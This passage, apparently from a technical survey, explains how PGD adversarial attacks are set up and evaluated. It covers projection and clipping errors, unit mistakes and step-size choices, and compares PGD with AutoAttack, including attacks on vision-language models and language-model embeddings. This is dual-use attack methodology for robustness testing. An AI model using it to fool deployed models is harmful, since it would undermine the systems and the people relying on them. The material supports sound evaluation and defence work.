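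*Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) argues that, because each pixel has its own finite budget, an attack's success depends critically on which regions it changes and in what order. Under an L∞ budget, however, using up one pixel's allowance takes nothing away from any other pixel. A badly ordered attack still wastes iterations and may steer the search towards a worse point.

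Under an L2 budget, however, increasing the change to one pixel can reduce the change to another. Suppose the current change to two pixels is (3, 4), ε is 5, and the next step is (1, 0). The sum, (4, 4), has length 5.66, so projection shrinks it to (3.54, 3.54). The change to the second pixel falls by 0.46 even though its slope was zero, and the image moves by 0.71 instead of 1. If the step had pointed in the same direction as the existing change, projection would have cancelled all of it.

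L1 projection removes most of a step that makes small changes to many coordinates. Suppose a perturbation of (3, 1) uses up a budget of 4, and a step adds 0.1 to each of 100 unchanged coordinates. The total is now 14, and projection subtracts 0.098 from every change to bring it back to 4. Each new change shrinks from 0.1 to 0.002, and together they add up to only 0.2. If the step had added 1 to each of ten coordinates, the new changes would have added up to 1.67 after projection. This is another reason for L1 attacks to change few pixels at a time.

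### Clipping the total, the step or the gradient

The budget limits the total change from the original image, so the clip must be centred on the original. Of these two lines for an L∞ attack, only the first enforces the budget:

```
x′ ← clip(x′ + step, x − ε, x + ε)
x′ ← x′ + clip(step, −ε, ε)
```

The second line limits each step separately, so the total perturbation can exceed the budget. With a budget of 8 and 40 steps of 2, a pixel could move by 80. The model's accuracy would probably fall sharply, and the result would apply to a budget up to ten times the stated one. Centring the clip on the previous iterate has the same effect.

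Clipping the gradient, a common way to stabilise training, doesn't enforce the perturbation budget. Limiting each component of the gradient to between −1 and 1 leaves its sign unchanged, so it has no effect on a sign step. But it harms a normalised L2 step by shrinking the largest components, which turns the step away from the steepest direction.

The timing of clipping also matters. *Beyond Random Starts* (2026) tested something close to finding a change with a large budget and clipping it once at the end. It trained a network to generate image changes in a few passes, without using gradients at attack time. When the network was trained for a budget of 16/255 and its output was rescaled or clipped to 8/255, the resulting changes succeeded on at most 5.3% of image pairs, compared with 22.1% for a network trained at 8/255 from the start. The same problem probably affects PGD, because a change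 that works at full size may not work after most of its values have shrunk. L1-APGD also starts with too large a budget, but it continues to search after each projection.

### Errors of unit and range

A correct projection still gives a wrong result if ε is in the wrong units. Many image models first rescale their input by subtracting the mean of each colour channel and dividing by its standard deviation s. If the attack works on these rescaled values, a budget of ε in pixel units must be converted to ε/s. With s = 0.25, a typical value, a budget of 8/255 (0.031) should become 0.125. An evaluator who leaves it at 0.031 allows a change of only 2/255 in the original image, a quarter of the stated budget, so the model looks more robust than it is. The step size needs the same conversion.

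The valid range also changes, from [0, 1] to [−m/s, (1 − m)/s]. With m = 0.5 and s = 0.25, that is [−2, 2]. Code that still clips to [0, 1] treats every pixel darker than average as invalid, and here the order of the clips matters. If the range clip comes last, it raises all those pixels to average brightness. This can exceed the budget many times over, and it makes the model look too weak. If the budget clip comes last, the perturbation stays within budget, but a pixel well below average always ends up at +ε regardless of its gradient, which can make the model look too strong.

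For L2 and L1 budgets, dividing ε by s is correct only if all channels have the same standard deviation. Otherwise, the same change in pixel units has a different size in each channel after rescaling. Making the rescaling the first layer of the model is simpler, because the attack then works with ordinary pixel values and backpropagation includes the rescaling in the gradient.

Setting the budget for the wrong input range causes similar errors. Some models expect pixel values from −1 to 1, which is twice as wide as the usual range of 0 to 1, so a budget of 8/255 for these models equals 4/255 on the usual scale. If pixels are stored as 0 to 255, a budget of 8/255 is about 0.03 of one brightness level, and the attack has almost no effect. If pixels run from 0 to 1, a budget of 8 doesn't limit the attack, because two valid pixel values can differ by at most 1.

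Published results also contain such errors. Croce and Hein found one L1 evaluation listed at ε = 2000/255, about 7.8, but its authors told them that the reported accuracy of 55.0% was for ε = 12. In Croce and Hein's own tests, the same model had 51.9% accuracy under L1-AutoAttack at ε = 12 and 60.6% at ε = 8, so the listed budget made the model look less robust than it was.

Rounding is a smaller problem. PGD produces fractional pixel values, but image files usually store whole numbers from 0 to 255. Rounding moves each value by up to half a level, which can undo an adversarial example that only just succeeded. With an L∞ budget of 8/255, rounding cannot push a pixel over the budget, because the limits on either side of its original value are whole numbers. A budget of 0.03 is 7.65 levels, so a change of that size rounds to 8 and exceeds the budget. Code that drops the fraction instead of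 rounding turns +7.65 into +7 and −7.65 into −8, which weakens upward changes and pushes downward ones over the budget.

Rounding can weaken an L2 attack on a large image even more. A 336 by 336 pixel image has 338,688 colour values. A change of length 0.5 spread evenly over them moves each value by only 0.22 of a level, so rounding erases it completely. If the threat model covers image files, the evaluator should round the image before testing whether the model still errs. If it allows fractional values, the evaluation should say so.

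Measuring the finished images directly reveals most of these errors. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) measured the largest change in its stored adversarial images and found exactly 8/255 for every combination of model and dataset. A larger value would have meant that the clipping was broken, and a much smaller one that the attack wasn't using its full budget.

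### Images for vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and a text prompt and answers in text. An encoder turns the image into a series of vectors, which the language model processes along with the prompt. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) defines the budget on the input image, before the encoder, so the pixel units and the projections are the same as for a classifier.

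Evaluations should also state whether the attacker may change the prompt, and at what resolution the budget applies, since these models often resize images before encoding them. An L∞ budget means the same at any resolution, but the L2 and L1 sizes of a fixed change to every value grow with the number of pixels. Changing every value by 8/255 gives an L2 size of 1.74 for a CIFAR-10 image and 18.3 for a 336 by 336 image. Croce and Hein accordingly raised their L1 budget from 12 for CIFAR-10 to 60 for ImageNet.

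The usual budgets don't guarantee that a change is invisible. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* compared its 8/255 attacks with harmless edits using LPIPS, which compares neural network features to measure how different two images look. The average LPIPS distance from the originals was 0.067 for the attacked images, 0.074 for cropping two pixels and resizing, and 0.006 for saving as a nearly lossless JPEG. A minority of the attack changes were visible on close inspection.

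Visibility also depends on the picture. *VIP* (2025), which uses adversarial changes to hide private regions of photographs from such models, found that a fixed budget can make changes more visible, especially in uniform areas. Its attack produced better-looking images without a fixed budget than with an L∞ budget of 0.2. Liang and colleagues found no rigorous justification for the customary ε = 0.03. They add that which of two models is more robust may depend on the budget, and recommend measuring the smallest successful change for each image instead of fixing a budget.

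A very large budget is useful for testing the attack itself. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, ran untargeted PGD on 500 questions about photographs, with budgets from 2/255 to 255/255. A budget of 255/255 lets the attacker replace the photograph with any image, including one that shows a different answer. Yet at that budget LLaVA-1.5-13B still answered 51.4% of the questions correctly, down from 87.4% on clean images, and Llama 3.2 Vision answered 31.4% correctly, down from 41.6%.

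Llama's accuracy also did not fall steadily as the budget grew. It was 32.4% at 4/255, 36.2% at 16/255 and 37.4% at 128/255. Every change allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 128/255, so the true robust accuracy on the same questions cannot rise. Sampling may explain part of the difference, since the margin of error was three to four points. Fox and colleagues interpret Llama's small losses as a sign of robustness and suggest that its architecture and training data may be responsible. A weak attack explains the figures at least as well, and they report no test that would rule it out. They describe clipping to between 0 and 1 "for normalised images", which is correct if the pixels were rescaled to that range but not if they were rescaled by mean and standard deviation. The paper doesn't say which the code used, so a clipping error is only one possible cause.

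### Text and embeddings

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token can't be changed by a small amount the way a pixel value can, so one way to set a budget is to count the tokens changed. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes budgets of one to five substituted tokens, and also budgets based on the distance in meaning between the original and altered text. A token budget is easy to interpret, but PGD cannot take small steps from one token to another.

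PGD can change embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model, in small steps. The evaluator projects the change onto an L∞ or L2 budget as before. Embeddings don't have a fixed minimum and maximum, as pixels do, so the evaluator doesn't need a second clip. The lack of a fixed scale also makes ε hard to interpret. If someone multiplied all of a model's embeddings by 10 and adjusted the next layer to compensate, the model would give the same answers, but the same ε would allow a tenth of the effective change.

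Comparing a perturbation budget with the distances between token embeddings can show how large the budget is. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) measured the L∞ distance from each of the 30,522 token embeddings in BERT-tiny, a small language model, to its nearest neighbour. The closest pair was 0.030 apart, and the median distance was 0.106. The paper's budgets of 0.001 to 0.002 are therefore at most 7% of the distance between the closest two tokens, far too small to turn one word into another.

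*Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) mapped each altered embedding back to the most similar token and found that the tokens could stay the same even when the model's internal representations shifted substantially. A small ε thus doesn't imply a small effect, and a successful embedding attack may not correspond to any text a user could type. *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (2025) describes such attacks as impractical in the real world, where attackers usually submit text, but useful as a very fast way to measure robustness when the evaluator has full access to the model.

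Some evaluations choose ε based on the attack success rate it produces. *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic* (2025) tried five embedding budgets, expressed as proportions, on Llama-3-8B and kept the one that gave a good success rate on each dataset. It chose 0.02 for SingleEq and 0.005 for GSM8K, both sets of arithmetic problems, and 0.03 for StrategyQA, a set of reasoning questions. This is reasonable for a study of how models fail, but readers cannot use the success rates to judge which dataset is harder to attack, because the largest chosen budget is six times the smallest.

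The size of an embedding budget also depends on whether it applies to each token or to the whole prompt. If each of 100 tokens may change by an L2 length of ε, the whole prompt may change by up to 10ε. Comparing embedding budgets between evaluations therefore requires knowing the norm, whether it covers each token or the whole prompt, and how far apart the model's token embeddings are.

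## Why this attack became the standard test

Projected gradient descent (PGD) was a standard optimisation method long before anyone used it to attack neural networks. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced a related one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method, in 2014. Two years later, Kurakin and colleagues replaced the single step with many small, clipped ones, which gave the modern L∞ attack except for the random start. Mądry and colleagues added the random start in 2017, called the attack PGD, and used it both to train networks and to test them. They also argued that a network that resists PGD should resist every other attack that relies on gradients. If they were right, evaluators could run one attack that takes fairly little compute instead of running dozens.

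### Robustness as a min-max problem

The argument starts from a single formula. With θ for the network's parameters, training should

minimise over θ the average, over images x with labels y, of max over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y).

In the formula, the attacker performs the inner maximisation and the trainer performs the outer minimisation. Mądry and colleagues trace formulas of this kind to Abraham Wald's statistical work in the 1930s and 1940s.

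A small enough average worst-case loss guarantees robustness. A model can misclassify an image only if it gives the correct class a probability of one half or less, which means a loss of at least 0.69. For any network with an average worst-case loss of 0.05, at most 0.05/0.69 of the images, or about 7%, can have an adversarial example within the budget.

But the guarantee needs the true maximum, and PGD may stop at a lower loss. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) points out that lowering the loss PGD finds does not necessarily lower the worst-case loss. A network could have an average loss of 0.05 under PGD and still have an adversarial example for every image. The case for PGD therefore depends on how close the loss it finds is to the maximum.

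Earlier researchers expected maximising the loss to be intractable, so they used the linear approximation behind FGSM. Mądry and colleagues instead examined the local maxima of the loss.

### A hundred thousand random starts

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" tested PGD on MNIST and CIFAR-10 test images from many random starting points within the L∞ budget, using both normally and adversarially trained networks. The loss rose similarly from each start and levelled off after a few steps. For five images from each dataset, the paper used 100,000 starts per image and continued each run until the loss stopped rising. The final losses for each image were close together, with no outliers, and were much lower on the adversarially trained networks.

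The runs ended at different peaks, about as far apart as random points within the perturbation budget. The loss dipped along the straight line between two of these peaks, though it stayed well above the loss at a random point. The loss around these images seems to have many separate peaks of similar height, so a single run reaches nearly as high a loss as the best of 100,000 runs.

From this, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that PGD is a "universal" first-order adversary. First-order attacks use only the gradients of the loss. They concede that the loss might have much higher peaks in isolated places, but argue that gradient methods would struggle to find them. They compare defending against only first-order attacks to modern cryptography, which protects against attackers with limited computing time rather than every conceivable attacker.

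The experiment is strong evidence that more restarts would rarely find a much higher peak for the images tested. If more than 0.003% of the starting points for an image had led to such a peak, 100,000 runs would have had at least a 95% chance of finding one. But the claim about all first-order attacks on all networks is an extrapolation. Every run used the same loss and update rule, so the experiment doesn't show what a different gradient attack would find. It also covers only ten images and four networks, and random starts give far less consistent results on some models, such as the digit classifier that Mosbach and colleagues attacked.

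### An error in the theory of training

Training also needs the gradient of the worst-case loss with respect to the parameters. Mądry and colleagues compute the gradient at the adversarial image that PGD found, as if that image were fixed, and step against it. They justify this with Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation. It gives the rate at which the worst-case loss changes when the parameters move in a direction h:

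max over all δ* of h · ∇θL(θ, x + δ*, y),

where δ* ranges over every change that ties for the highest loss. If only one change attains the maximum, stepping against its gradient lowers the worst-case loss, provided the step is small enough. Mądry and colleagues state a corollary that this works for any maximiser, even when several tie.

That corollary is false. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* gives a counterexample in which the step raises the worst-case loss at any learning rate. For a simpler example, suppose a network has two parameters, and two changes to an image tie for the highest loss, with gradients (2, 1) and (−1, 1). For small s, a step of −s(2, 1) lowers the first loss by about 5s but raises the second by about s, so the worst-case loss rises. A step of −s(0, 1) would have lowered both. The proof is flawed because it shows only that the worst-case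 loss rises along the gradient. This doesn't imply that the loss falls in the opposite direction, since with ties it can rise in both.

*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) attributes the flaw to relying on a single adversarial example, since making a model less sensitive to one may make it more sensitive to others. Exact ties for the highest peak are probably rare, but the random starts found many peaks of nearly equal height, so an ordinary training step may often lower one and leave another as the new maximum.

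The error weakens the theory of adversarial training but doesn't affect PGD's use as a test. Training also worked in practice, with the loss under PGD falling steadily.

### The networks that made PGD's name

Mądry and colleagues trained a small MNIST network on adversarial images made with 40 steps of PGD, using a step size of 0.01 and a perturbation budget of 0.3. Its accuracy was 98.8% on clean images, 95.6% under FGSM, and 93.2% under PGD with 40 steps from one start. Accuracy dropped to 89.3% when PGD ran for 100 steps from each of 20 starts. The same network trained normally had 99.2% accuracy on clean images and 6.4% under FGSM.

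Training on CIFAR-10 used seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8, with pixel values on a 0-to-255 scale. The table compares three copies of the same large network that differ only in how they were trained.

| Training images | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Altered by FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Altered by PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

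The middle row was a strong reason to test with more than one step. The network trained on FGSM images classified FGSM images more accurately than clean ones, so an evaluator using only FGSM would have judged it almost perfectly robust, but PGD fooled it on every image. Mądry and colleagues explain that FGSM produces such a narrow set of altered images that the network can learn to recognise them.

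The main evidence for the conjecture was that the PGD-trained networks also withstood other attacks. The CIFAR-10 network kept 46.8% accuracy when PGD used a margin loss, and 64.2% on adversarial images made for an independently trained copy. However, these tests had limited variety because all the attacks except FGSM were versions of PGD with another loss, a chosen target or another network's gradients.

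Mądry and colleagues released both networks and invited others to attack them. The most informative later test is in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020), which introduced AutoAttack. AutoAttack lowered the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%, and the MNIST network's from 89.62% to 88.50%. These drops are small, so the conjecture was nearly right for the networks that inspired it.

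On the MNIST network, the strongest part of AutoAttack was a random search that uses no gradients. Alone, it reduced accuracy to 88.56%, while the best gradient-based part reduced it to 90.57%. This doesn't contradict the conjecture, which covers only first-order attacks, but it shows that resisting gradient attacks doesn't guarantee robustness. The gradient-based parts may have done worse because the network's first layer had learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold. Small changes to those pixels don't change the loss, so the gradient doesn't indicate how to change them.

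### PGD against a certificate

Certificates can be used to check an attack's results against something close to a network's true robustness. Zhang and colleagues train networks for which certificates are easy to compute. Their method calculates limits on how far the allowed changes to an image can move the class scores, and certifies the image if those limits guarantee that the correct class keeps the highest score.

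Croce and Hein tested one of these MNIST networks with a budget of 0.3. Its clean accuracy was 98.38%.

| Source of the figure | Accuracy | What it shows about robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate | 93.32% | at least this high |
| AutoAttack | 93.96% | at most this high |
| PGD, α = ε/4, 100 steps from each of 5 starts | 95.23% | at most this high |
| Originally reported | 96.38% | at most this high |

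The true figure lies between 93.32% and 93.96%, so PGD overstated it by 1.3 to 1.9 percentage points. That error is small for a rough estimate of the network's robustness, but PGD was less good at finding adversarial examples. Between 4.4% and 5.1% of the test images were vulnerable, meaning that the network classified them correctly but some allowed change would fool it. PGD found an adversarial example for only 3.15% of the test images, so it missed roughly a third of the vulnerable ones.

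Zhang and colleagues compared certificates with 200 steps of PGD. Their best MNIST network at the same budget had a certified accuracy of 92.98% and an accuracy under PGD of 93.95%. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, the two figures were 33.06% and 34.58%. Robust accuracy lies between the two figures, so PGD overstated it by at most about 1 point on MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. At the smaller CIFAR-10 budget of 2/255, the gap was 5.75 points, but either a weak certificate or a weak attack could explain it.

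PGD does well in these results, but they come from unusual networks, and it could do much worse on networks that nobody can certify. Training for certificates limits how much a network's scores can vary within the budget, which may make the loss easier to maximise. It also greatly reduces accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network for the 8/255 budget classified only 46% of clean images correctly.

### PGD against an ensemble

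For most models, the best available way to check PGD is to compare it with a stronger attack. Doldo and colleagues ran 1,000 steps of PGD with α = ε/4 on twelve defended models and compared the resulting accuracy with the accuracy RobustBench lists under its ensemble of attacks. On ImageNet, PGD came within 1 percentage point of the ensemble on four of five models. On CIFAR-10, it came within 3 points on all three models, and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, it came within 7 points on all four.

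The results suggest that PGD gives tighter estimates on larger images, but they can't establish this, because the ImageNet models also had different architectures and were attacked with half the perturbation budget (4/255 instead of 8/255). The ensemble's figure is itself only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so PGD's estimate could match it and still be far from the true value.

One of the CIFAR-10 models, trained with additional unlabelled images, had 62.01% accuracy after 1,000 steps of PGD but 59.53% under AutoAttack. PGD therefore missed existing adversarial examples for at least 248 of the 10,000 test images. More PGD computation may not help much, since Croce and Hein got 61.86% on this model from five runs of 100 steps.

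### The re-test of 49 models

The strongest evidence against relying on PGD comes from the paper in which Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack. They re-tested 49 models from recent papers on defences, 43 of them trained to resist L∞ changes and six to resist L2 changes. With the same settings throughout, AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original paper for 48 of the models. The difference was over 10 percentage points for 13 models and over 30 for eight. One MNIST model's accuracy fell from 64.25% to zero. For the remaining model, trained on CIFAR-10, the original evaluation had used up to 180 restarts of a PGD variant, and AutoAttack gave an accuracy 0.03 points higher.

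The original papers used various attacks and settings, so these differences do not directly measure PGD's weakness. A poor result could come from PGD itself or from careless use of it. Croce and Hein also ran ordinary PGD on the 43 L∞ models, with the cross-entropy loss and 100 steps of size ε/4 from each of five starts. The table shows five CIFAR-10 models at a budget of 8/255.

| Defence | Clean | Reported | PGD | AutoAttack |
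|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, the 2017 network | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.83% | 44.04% |
| Adversarial training with unlabelled images | 89.69% | 62.5% | 61.86% | 59.53% |
| A penalty on the network's input gradients | 93.79% | 15.5% | 1.89% | 0.26% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 92.82% | 66.9% | 69.10% | 26.93% |
| A replacement for the usual training loss | 93.52% | 31.4% | 85.73% | 0.00% |

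PGD was nearly as good as AutoAttack on the first three models. The third model's original evaluation was weak, and a standard PGD run would have revealed the model's weakness. PGD failed badly on the last two. The bilaterally trained model looks 24 points more robust than the 2017 network under PGD, but 17 points less robust under AutoAttack.

PGD's robustness estimate was within 5 points of AutoAttack's for 29 of the 43 models, 5 to 10 points higher for three, and more than 10 points higher for eleven. The median gap was 3.2 points. PGD therefore usually overestimates robustness slightly but sometimes does so by a wide margin, and the PGD result alone isn't enough to tell how large the error is.

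Among the 13 models with the largest falls, the PGD run came within 5 points of AutoAttack on three. PGD with a margin loss instead of cross-entropy came within 1 point on three more. Targeted attacks revealed the weakness of six of the remaining seven, and the gradient-free search revealed that of the last. Most of these failures contradict the broad form of the conjecture, because other first-order attacks succeeded where PGD on the cross-entropy loss had not. Much of this evidence doesn't contradict a narrower version that covers only attacks maximizing the same loss, but that version is much less useful to an evaluator.

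The sample was not random, since Croce and Hein could test only models that they could obtain or retrain. Many of the models also had new defences, which may disrupt gradients more often than ordinary adversarial training does. The share of failures could therefore be lower among models in general, but most robustness evaluations are done to test new defences.

### Why people kept using it

PGD has practical advantages that don't depend on the conjecture. It needs one gradient per step and takes only a few lines of code. When every attack on an image fails, AutoAttack takes about 1,900 gradient-based steps and evaluates the model up to 5,000 more times, while a 20-step PGD run takes only 20 steps. But Doldo and colleagues estimate that 1,000 PGD steps on every ImageNet test image take about as much computation as training for 100 passes through the dataset.

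On all five ImageNet models that Doldo and colleagues tested, the median successful PGD attack took three steps. They therefore recommend running PGD first, so that slower attacks are needed only on images where PGD failed.

PGD is also fast enough to run during training. With seven steps per image, each update needs seven gradients for the attack and one for the parameters, so training takes about eight times as long as usual. This is slow but possible, whereas running AutoAttack at every update would not be.

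The success of training models on PGD images also helped PGD's reputation as a test. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018) calls this training the only defence shown to be somewhat robust. Two years later, Croce and Hein found that the most robust CIFAR-10 models in their re-test still used variations of it. This shows that PGD generates useful training images, but a good training method need not be a sufficient test. Training on PGD images can improve a model on average even if PGD misses the rare change that an evaluator needs to find to break the model.

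The two released networks also became a standard. According to Croce and colleagues, researchers commonly tested new attacks on them and on one other pair of adversarially trained models. PGD performs well on such models, so this habit probably hid its failures on other models. Croce and colleagues also warn that some attacks may have become specialised to these few networks.

### The minimum test today

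Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as "the minimal test for any new defense", not as the ultimate attack. RobustBench adopted it for its L∞ and L2 leaderboards, and the RobustBench maintainers run the test themselves instead of relying on each model's authors. The RobustBench software's documentation still gives the robustness of its models as their accuracy under AutoAttack. No institution enforces this standard, but a new defence for image classifiers now falls short of it if evaluated only with PGD.

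AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness. Croce and colleagues invite attacks designed for a particular model, especially when AutoAttack warns that its result may be unreliable, and list the lowest accuracy anyone has found. For the three leading CIFAR-10 models in 2021, an additional targeted attack lowered the measured accuracy by at most 0.06 points. But a different attack lowered it by more than 2 points for the MeanSparse model described earlier.

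The benchmark also excludes models whose gradients are generally zero, models that make random choices, and models that solve an optimisation problem for each input. Croce and colleagues argue that these features often make attacks harder without adding much robustness, and that no standard test handles them reliably. Evaluators have to design an attack for each such defence, usually by modifying PGD. For a model that makes random choices, for example, they can average the gradient over several runs.

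*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) found that even simple detectors recognise nearly all of AutoAttack's images at the usual budget of 8/255. It concludes that the test is unrealistically strong, because a real system could reject such images. This is a fair criticism of the budget as a model of real attacks, but it doesn't show that the reported accuracy is too low, since the classifier still gets those images wrong. AutoAttack also doesn't try to avoid detectors, so the result doesn't show how well they would work against an attacker who does.

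PGD often remains the main test outside standard image classification. Fox and colleagues used it on vision-language models in 2025, and Durgule used it on clothing-image classifiers in 2026. One of AutoAttack's losses compares class scores and needs at least four classes, so AutoAttack is harder to apply to models that have only two classes or answer in free text. PGD works with any loss that has a useful gradient.

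## Choosing the step size

The step size α and the step count T determine how far PGD can move an image and how closely it can approach a maximum of the loss. If α is too small, the attack runs out of steps before it reaches the highest-loss image within the perturbation budget. If α is too large, it keeps overshooting the maximum. Either mistake can make a model look more robust than it is.

### How far the attack can move

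In an L∞ attack, each sign step moves a coordinate by at most α, so T steps move it by at most αT. An attack that starts from the original image therefore needs αT ≥ ε to reach the edge of the perturbation budget. A random start may put a coordinate at −ε when the loss is highest at +ε, and moving between them requires αT ≥ 2ε.

If the total travel (step size times step count) is less than 2ε, only some coordinates can reach the edge their gradient points to. After a uniform random start, each coordinate's distance from that edge is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2ε, so a total travel of ε is enough for half of the coordinates, and 1.5ε is enough for three quarters.

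An attack may need more travel than it takes to cross the interval, because a slope can change sign during the run. In the two-pixel example used earlier to compare FGSM with smaller steps, the second value rose to 2 before falling to −8. It moved a total of 12 to end 8 from its start, so the attack needed 1.5ε of travel even though it began at the original image.

The same limit holds for L2 attacks, where T steps of length α move the image at most αT, and usually less because the steps point in different directions. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) found that some standard step sizes never brought PGD to the edge of the budget, so the effective budget was well below the stated ε. It chose larger steps by treating the attack as a random walk. A random walk of T steps of length α ends about α√T from its start, which suggests a step of about ε/√T, or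 ε/10 for 100 steps. This choice is cautious because successive gradients are usually more aligned than random directions, so the attack usually travels farther than a random walk would.

### How precisely it can settle

A sign step has the same length at any distance from a peak. Once a coordinate is within α of its peak, the next step overshoots, the slope reverses, and the following step brings it back. Unless it lands exactly on the peak, it keeps alternating between two points α apart. The nearer point is at most α/2 from the peak, and the farther one may be almost α away.

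If an attack without randomness returns to an earlier image, it repeats the same cycle until it runs out of steps. Doldo and colleagues stop such runs early, which saves computation without weakening the attack.

*Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* (2020) proves that, for L2 budgets, PGD with a small constant step size α comes within a distance proportional to √α of a local optimum after a number of iterations proportional to 1/α². By these bounds, halving the distance takes a quarter of the step size and 16 times as many iterations. The proof requires a network width proportional to the number of inputs to the power 2.5. For a CIFAR-10 image that is about 500 million units, ignoring constants, so the result is only a rough guide to real models.

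On real images, clipping often makes the limit on precision less important by holding many coordinates exactly at the edge of the budget, as it did in the seven-step test by Yang and colleagues.

### One coordinate, five step sizes

Suppose one coordinate of the perturbation, δ, starts at 0 with a budget of 8, and the loss is −(δ − 5)². The loss reaches its maximum of 0 when δ is 5. The table shows the results of 20 sign steps.

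| Step size α | Total travel | Path of the attack | Best loss | Last loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | Reaches 2, still climbing | −9 | −9 |
| 0.4 | 8 | Alternates between 4.8 and 5.2 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| 2 | 40 | Alternates between 4 and 6 | −1 | −1 |
| 8 | 160 | Alternates between 8 and 0 | −9 | −25 |
| 16 | 320 | Alternates between 8 and −8 | −9 | −169 |

Step sizes of 0.1 and 8 give the same best loss. With a step size of 0.1, the attack stops 3 short of the peak, but it would get there if it ran for 50 steps. A step size of 8 makes it overshoot the peak by 3, and running more steps would not bring it any closer.

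In the last two rows, an attack that kept only its last point would end with a loss of −25, the same as the unaltered input, or −169, which is far worse for the attack.

The loss can level off below its peak. With α = 2, it reaches −1 after two steps and stays there. Durgule ran 20 steps of ε/4 on clothing-image classifiers and took the fact that the loss levelled off as a sign that 20 steps were enough. That is reasonable evidence that more steps of the same size would add little, but a different step size might have led to a higher loss.

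### Three common rules

Evaluators often set the step size α to ε/4, ε/10 or 2.5ε/T, where T is the number of steps. With ε/4 and ε/10, the precision is fixed and the total travel grows with T. With 2.5ε/T, extra steps make the attack more precise and the total travel is always 2.5ε, which is enough to cross the whole interval from the worst random start with ε/2 left for corrections. This rule gives the same step size as ε/4 when T is 10 and as ε/10 when T is 25.

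The 2.5ε/T rule appears to come from a later version of the paper by Mądry and colleagues, which used 100 steps of size 2.5ε/100. The original 2017 version doesn't contain the rule. The attacks in that version use fixed step sizes, and the step size multiplied by the number of steps ranges from 1.33ε to 5ε.

The table compares these attacks with two settings from the Torchattacks attack library. The last column gives the share of coordinates that could move from a random start to the edge their gradient points to, if gradients never changed sign and the valid pixel range didn't interfere. The CIFAR-10 rows use the 0-to-255 scale.

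| Setting | ε | α | T | Total travel | Coordinates able to reach the edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, usual attack | 0.3 | 0.01 | 40 | 1.33ε | 67% |
| MNIST, longer attack | 0.3 | 0.01 | 100 | 3.33ε | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, training attack | 8 | 2 | 7 | 1.75ε | 88% |
| CIFAR-10, strongest test attack | 8 | 2 | 20 | 5ε | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, attack used for loss plots | 8 | 0.3 | 100 | 3.75ε | 100% |
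| Torchattacks, default | 8 | 2 | 10 | 2.5ε | 100% |
| Torchattacks, example in the documentation | 8 | 1 | 10 | 1.25ε | 63% |

The usual MNIST attack is less limited by its total travel of 0.4 than the table suggests, because most MNIST pixels are black or nearly white. A black pixel can only become brighter, so its allowed interval runs from 0 to 0.3, and the attack can cross all of it. Only pixels between 0.1 and 0.9 have an interval longer than 0.4. Still, the setting leaves little room for corrections. Going from 40 steps to 100 with the same α lowered the accuracy of the adversarially trained network from 93.2% to 91.8%, although this comparison can't separate the effect of extra travel from that of extra gradient evaluations. Mosbach and colleagues' weak attack on logit pairing, described earlier, used the same 40-step setting.

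The default settings in Torchattacks follow the 2.5ε/T rule exactly, but the example in its documentation uses half the step size with the same number of steps. An evaluator who copies the example may unknowingly run an attack that can travel only half as far. The documentation of Captum, a library for interpreting and testing models, says that the number of steps "usually guarantees that the perturbation can reach the border". The number of steps alone cannot guarantee this, because the distance also depends on the step size.

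### When PGD does worse than a single step

In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) report a case in which PGD was weaker than FGSM. They attacked small neural networks that detect phishing links and malicious network traffic. The inputs were tables of features, such as connection times and byte counts, rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. They tested ten budgets from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations and averaged the accuracy over that range, so a higher average means a weaker attack. Their PGD attack took ten steps of 0.01 at every budget.

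Ten steps of 0.01 can move a feature by at most 0.1. Starting from the original input, the attack could therefore reach the edge of the allowed region for budgets up to 0.1, but only a third of the way there at a budget of 0.3. FGSM reaches the edge in one step at every budget. Rajhans and Khawarev then varied the step size, always with ten steps. The table gives their results for the network-traffic dataset and the largest change each attack could make to a feature, averaged over budgets from 0 to 0.3. This average assumes that PGD started from the original input, but the paper doesn't specify the starting point.

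| Attack | α | Total travel | Average largest change | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | ε | ε | 0.150 | 0.713 |
| PGD | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.046 | 0.776 |
| PGD | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.083 | 0.761 |
| PGD | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.133 | 0.724 |
| PGD | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.150 | 0.679 |
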